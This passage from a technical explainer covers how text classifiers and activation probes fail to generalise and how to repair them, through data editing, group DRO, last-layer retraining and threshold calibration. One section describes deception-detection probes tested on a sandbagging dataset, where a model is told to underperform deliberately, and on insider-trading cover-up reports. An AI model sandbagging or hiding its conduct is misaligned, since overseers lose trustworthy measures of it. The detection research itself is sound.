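This is strong evidence that form matters, with two reservations. First, the instructions to GPT-4o asked for words that sound similar, and one suggested replacement for "launder money" was "lauder clothes", so some rewrites may have been odd enough to confuse any classifier. Second, results at one threshold again don't show how the sentences rank. A probe on Gemma-3-4B flagged about 99% of the AdvBench originals and 76% of their rewrites. Under the same assumption of normal scores, it would rank an original above a rewrite in about 88% of pairs, which would mean it also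 responded to the harmful words. Counting how many originals outscore their own rewrites would test this without assuming normal scores.

In the last step, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing. Now the probes passed 83% to 100% of them. Laid out by harm and phrasing, the results for AdvBench and HarmBench have an empty cell:

| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
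| Harmful prompts flagged | about 99% | not reported |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 64% to 79% | 0% to 17% |

The lower row shows that phrasing had a large effect when the content stayed harmless. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts as well would have shown whether the probes also respond to harm. If paraphrasing lowered the scores of these prompts just as much, the probes would classify them as harmless too, and the "recovery" would only mean that paraphrased prompts look unlike the malicious training data. If the probes still flagged most of the harmful paraphrases, they would be using harm as well as phrasing.

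The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe but alarming prompts in XSTest. The results changed little with the layer, the type of classifier, or whether the language model had been trained to follow instructions. When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right on at least 96% of prompts in each of four datasets. They conclude that the models can detect harmful prompts, but that the probes fail to use this ability. The comparison would have been fairer if they had also asked the models about the harmless rewrites and the XSTest prompts.

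The tests are good evidence that these probes depended heavily on phrasing and alarming words. They don't support the paper's stronger claim that shallow learning is inherent to probing, because each probe learned from only one malicious dataset and one harmless one, which differed in many ways besides harmfulness. Fomin's probes, which were trained on many datasets, did worse on datasets left out of training but did not collapse.

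### Which tests to run, and in what order

| Test | Failure it detects | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only or partial-input baseline | Cues alone can solve the dataset. | The classifier may not use those cues. |
| Held-out topics | The classifier does worse on new subjects. | The task itself may differ between topics, or related topics may share words. |
| Masking topic words | The trained classifier depends on those words. | Masking damages the text, and other words may reveal the topic. |
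| Minimal pairs and contrast sets | The score does not follow the target property. | The edit may change another cue, such as "because". |
| Changing only the surface feature | The score follows the surface feature. | The edit may make the sentence odd or alter its label. |
| Rewording with the same meaning | The score depends on phrasing. | The new version may be less clear or less familiar. |

The cheapest order starts with the data the builders already have:

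1. Train the baseline, and divide the held-out sentences into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. This takes minutes and suggests which cues to investigate. A weak baseline is no reason to stop.
2. Hold out topics, if the sentences have topic labels, and choose held-out topics that share little vocabulary with the rest.
3. Mask the suspected words, and mask random words for comparison.
4. Write minimal pairs on several topics, together with edits that change only the topic. People who have not seen the classifier's scores should check the labels. These edits give the most direct evidence, but they cost the most and only test the cues that someone has thought of.
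5. Reword both positive and negative sentences, so that a shift in all the scores does not pass for an improvement.

The builders should save the scores at every step as well as the decisions. For paired sentences, the most useful figures are how often the positive sentence scores higher and how much each edit changes the score.

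## Changing the data, the training or the threshold

Changing a classifier's training data, training method or threshold can improve its transfer and also test an explanation of why it transferred badly. If breaking the link between topic and label restores transfer, the link was a cause of the failure, provided that nothing else important changed. Joint training on 16 argument datasets improved transfer, but it also made the training set 16 times larger, which could explain some of the improvement. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because it may have left the link in place, as adversarial training partly did on the Reddit posts, or damaged something useful, as some of Fomin's repairs did.

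### Removing harmless comments about Wikipedia

The easiest change is to delete training examples. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, then tested it on tweets from two other datasets. The Wikipedia data contain 15,362 toxic comments and 144,324 normal ones.

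To see what the comments were about, the researchers used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and needs no labels. They sorted its 20 topics by hand. Two were general, with words such as "think" and "time". Seven contained swear words or terms connected with abuse, such as the names of groups that people often attack. The other eleven were mostly about running Wikipedia, with words such as "page", "edit" and "delete". These eleven covered 58% of the normal Wikipedia comments but only 18% of the toxic ones, so a classifier could learn to treat talk of editing as a sign that a comment is harmless. They covered only 21% of the normal tweets.

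Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then retrained the classifier without these comments. The table shows the share of each kind of tweet that it classified correctly.

| Tweets | All Wikipedia data | Normal comments on the eleven topics removed | All comments on the eleven topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
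| Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

On Wikipedia comments, macro F1 stayed at 0.89 in all three cases.

Removing the normal comments also shrank the dataset and raised the ratio of toxic to normal comments from about 1:9 to 1:4, so the researchers tested each of these changes separately. When they removed normal comments at random, the classifier caught more of the abuse but flagged more normal tweets. Tripling the size of a balanced training set made almost no difference. Only removing the Wikipedia topics improved the results on every kind of tweet. Moving the threshold could not have done that, because it always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The ranking must therefore have improved, so the link between Wikipedia topics and harmlessness was one cause of the poor transfer.

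It was a minor cause, though. The retrained classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. The Wikipedia annotators had labelled toxicity in general rather than sexism, and their data contain few examples of sexism. The original classifier also relied on swearing, and it correctly classified only 26% of the few normal tweets in the most explicitly offensive topic.

Removing every comment on the eleven topics helped less and slightly worsened the results on racist tweets. But it requires no toxicity labels, so builders can do it before paying annotators.

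### Adding edited examples

Deletion works only if the misleading examples are easy to separate from the rest. Builders can instead add combinations the source dataset lacks, for instance by training on minimal pairs. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,440 film reviews to reverse their sentiment. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes. A word they leave unchanged, such as "horror", then occurs equally often in both classes, so its log-odds weight is zero.

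The next table gives the accuracy of a linear word-count classifier and of BERT on original and revised test reviews:

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80% | 51% | 87% | 82% |
| 1,700 revised | 58% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| 3,400 original | 85% | 54% | 90% | 86% |
| 1,700 of each | 84% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

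The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Either most of what it had learned was in the parts that the workers left unchanged, or what it had learned about the other parts did not outweigh them once the opinion was reversed. In the last two rows, where the training sets are equally large, training on the mixture lowered scores on original reviews by one or two points and raised scores on revised ones by far more.

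The mixture also improved transfer. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and it gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained about four or five points on each dataset. Naive Bayes rose from 67% to 83% on the Amazon reviews.

They did the same for natural language inference, where a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Their edits removed the cue that made this possible. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on 8,300 ordinary sentence pairs was 60% accurate on ordinary test pairs. Its accuracy fell to 44% when edited pairs made up most of a training set of the same size, and to 32% when it was trained on edited pairs alone, slightly below the 35% from always choosing the most common label.

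Editing a review takes about five minutes and costs about $0.65, and it can also lower the weight of useful features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when editors change only some of the features that matter. If every editor turned an argument into a report by deleting "because", "should" would stay in both versions and lose weight, as "reactors" would. The classifier would then depend too heavily on "because". One response is to allow larger edits, as Howard, Singer and colleagues did in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) by using a language model to rewrite reviews. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both the source dataset and others, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

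### Putting every expression in every context

Builders can also generate a dataset without the misleading correlations. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) started from PLEAD, a dataset of real posts in which annotators had marked the phrases that name a target, make a threat, and so on. They combined these phrases so that each target occurred equally often with each hostile expression, and each expression occurred equally often in every class of post. They then used language models to turn the combinations into about 364,000 posts, many of them deliberately implausible.

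The researchers first trained a model to find threats in real posts. Its F1 was 74% on other real posts but only 57% on the balanced ones. It recognised "should be shot" as a threat against one group but not against another. When trained on a similar number of balanced posts, it scored 76% on balanced posts and 73% on real ones. The link between threats and their usual targets therefore caused much of the failure.

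The benefit was smaller for the full task of classifying posts by type of hate speech. Calabrese and colleagues replaced three quarters of the real training posts with balanced ones and tested the models on new combinations of targets and expressions. The F1 for marking the right phrases rose from 23% to 45%, but the F1 for classifying the posts rose only from about 47% to 50%. The same language models wrote the test posts and the balanced training posts, so part of the gain may come from their shared style.

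Balancing also lowers scores on real data. Hostile expressions are legitimate evidence of hate speech, but in the balanced posts they no longer indicate the class by themselves. On PLEAD, models that classified the post directly lost 12 points, while models that first marked phrases and derived the class from them lost less than two. When trained only on balanced posts, even the phrase-marking models lost almost 30 points.

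### Training for the worst group

If builders cannot change the data, they can change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the *loss*, a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, averaged over all examples. A small group of examples on which the surface feature is misleading barely affects this average. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss in whichever group is worst:

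min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and L_g is its average loss on group *g*. For the argument classifier, the four groups would be on-topic arguments, off-topic arguments, on-topic non-arguments and off-topic non-arguments.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave a practical algorithm for training a classifier so that groups with high losses have more influence. Each group has a weight. After each training example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the classifier in proportion to the group's new weight.

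In the earlier example with a topic word and a weak cue, the ordinary classifier is right on 95% of source sentences but on none of those where topic and label disagree. Group DRO would give the topic word a weight of zero, because any other weight would make the classifier do worse on one of the groups. Accuracy would then be 65% in every group and overall.

Group DRO initially failed in large networks. A network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so there is little worst-group loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large weights. On MultiNLI, they formed six groups from the three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word. Accuracy on the worst group was 66% with both ordinary training and unrestricted group DRO, but 78% when group DRO was stopped early. Giving each group equal weight resulted in 65%.

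Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for the sentences the finished classifier receives. Someone therefore has to suspect the surface feature and mark which training examples contain it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, need far fewer group labels. Their method has four steps:

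1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the other layers fixed.
3. Take a small held-out set in which every group is equally common, and compute the network's activations for it.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these activations, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and use it as the new last layer.

The comparison below uses BERT on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a dataset of comments that Borkan and colleagues collected. Each group in CivilComments combines a toxicity label with one of eight identities.

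| Method | Examples that need group labels | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set | 82.1% | 74.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |

When this repair works, it shows that the network had already learned to represent the target property, but its last layer gave the surface feature too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of birds, in which every water bird in the training set had water behind it and every land bird had land. The network's accuracy on the worst group rose from 38% to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. However, when a very simple surface feature matched the label in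 every training image and the target property was much harder to detect, the activations did not contain enough information about the property to recover it well.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold can make this kind of repair look better than it is. Toxic comments are rare in CivilComments, and group balancing makes them far more common in the retraining set. This alone raises the scores, so the classifier catches more toxic comments and wrongly flags more harmless ones, as it would with a lower threshold. Part of the gain on CivilComments may come from this shift. AUROCs for each group would show how much the ranking improved.

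Later work has supported the general idea but also found weaknesses. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2022 follow-up in which ordinary training produced features about as good as those from group DRO, and a 2023 method that does not need balanced groups because it gives more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that last-layer retraining on medical data can improve performance on the worst group, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

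An activation probe is already a single layer on top of a fixed network, so applying this method to a probe means refitting it on balanced data.

### Choosing which activations a probe can use

Builders often have no balanced data for deception, because realistic examples are scarce. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried restricting the information a probe could use. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it played roles that gave it a chance to lie, then tested them on three other datasets. In two, the model either reports on its use of insider information or has to confirm that it used none. In the third, which tests *sandbagging*, the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

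They described the role-play activations by their first 100 *principal components*, the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most. A greedy search then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

| Probe | Use of labels from the new dataset | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
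|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | none | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by greedy search | to choose components | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | none | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | to set the weights | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The greedy search kept an average of 14 or 15 components on these two datasets and performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the new data. The original probe therefore had the necessary information but ranked the responses badly because it gave too much weight to other components. The search used labels from the new dataset, so builders without such labels could not expect the same result.

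Simpler rules did not find the same components as the greedy search. One rule ranked components by their weights in the role-play probe. It used no new labels, except that it took the number of components from the greedy search, and it transferred about as badly as the original probe. Another ranked components by their weights in a probe trained on the new dataset. Despite using new labels, it did worse than chance on sandbagging.

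For the language-model selection, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. They had it describe the difference and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating given, in both runs. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. The selection used no data from the new datasets, although the researchers had picked the layer because it transferred best between domains in earlier work. This method closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on the insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. On the third dataset, the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.87, which left little to improve. All the results come from one language model and one source dataset with 231 usable examples.

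### Setting a threshold from a small sample

If the ranking is good and the scores have merely shifted, builders need only a few labels. Suppose the invented score model's scores are all 1 point lower in a new dataset where half the sentences are arguments. The builders want to catch about 90% of future arguments, so they label 80 random sentences and find 40 arguments.

They sort the 40 arguments by score and put the threshold just below the fourth-lowest, which misses three. If future arguments come from the same distribution, on average 4/41 of them, or about 10%, will score below the fourth-lowest of the 40, whatever the distribution's shape. With only 40 arguments, the actual share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 20%, so the true recall is probably between 80% and 97%. In the score model, the new threshold would be close to 0.

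To estimate precision, the builders run the classifier on fresh sentences and label a random 100 of those it flags. Suppose 82 are arguments. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where *p* is the measured precision, *n* the number of flagged sentences labelled, and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.82 and *n* = 100, this gives (0.839 ± 0.078) / 1.038, an interval from 0.73 to 0.88. If the builders need a precision of at least 0.7, they can use this threshold. If they need 0.8, they have to label more sentences.

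The same procedure cannot repair a wrong ranking, because moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores. Suppose the scores have not shifted, but topic is now independent of the label, so many non-arguments rank above arguments. To catch 90% of the arguments, the threshold has to drop to about −0.35, where the classifier also flags 81% of the non-arguments. Among 100 flagged sentences, about 53 would be arguments, a precision of 0.53 with an interval from 0.43 to 0.62. Flagging every sentence would give a precision of 0.5.

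Separate thresholds for on-topic and off-topic sentences would help a little. Using them is equivalent to subtracting 2 points from every on-topic score, which changes the ranking and raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64. However, the builders would need to know whether each new sentence is on-topic.

### Asking a language model instead

An instruction-tuned language model, one trained to follow written requests, can classify a sentence without training on a source dataset. Builders describe the target property in a prompt and ask whether the sentence has it. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, compared this approach with further training on 36 English datasets of hate speech and related content. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples converted into questions and answers. For the leave-one-dataset-out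 test, they trained nine more versions, each without a different one of the nine test datasets.

The test datasets contain 17 tasks, including finding toxic phrases and rewriting toxic posts. Five are closest to the classifiers discussed so far, because they only involve deciding whether a post is harmful in some general sense. The table gives average scores, which are macro F1 for these five tasks and most of the others.

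| Model | Five yes-or-no tasks | All 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 67 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted only | 75 | 55 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the other datasets | 73 | 56 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the same dataset only | 77 | 68 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on all datasets | 78 | 70 |

On the five yes-or-no tasks, training Qwen3-4B on other datasets recovered about half the difference between prompting it and training it on everything. GPT-5-mini, with only a prompt, did slightly better than Qwen3-4B trained on other datasets. On HatEval19, one of the five, GPT-5-mini scored 67, while Qwen3-4B scored 56 after training on that dataset's own training set. A large language model can therefore be a strong alternative when labels from the new dataset are unavailable, but on average it did worse than a small model trained on such labels.

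Training on other datasets lowered the score on 6 of the 17 tasks. Three of these involve deciding whether an offensive post is aimed at someone. In HatEval19, 51% of the training examples for this task are targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two datasets. Edman and colleagues suggest that the guidelines or the methods of collecting posts differed. In principle, builders could handle differences in definition by writing the new guideline into a prompt. The researchers did not test this because the guidelines for many of the datasets were unavailable.

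The researchers conclude that BERT-based specialist models could hardly generalise to new tasks in this way. A BERT classifier with a fixed set of labels can't be applied to a new kind of question, but it can be applied to the same yes-or-no question about posts from another dataset. The researchers did not test one on the left-out datasets, so their results don't show that language models transfer better than ordinary classifiers trained on the same collection. Some of these public datasets may also have been in the language models' training data, as the researchers acknowledge.

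A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" does not rank sentences, so builders have no threshold to adjust. If they can get the model's probabilities, they can use the probability of "yes" as a score, then measure its AUROC and set a threshold on the new dataset as with any other classifier.
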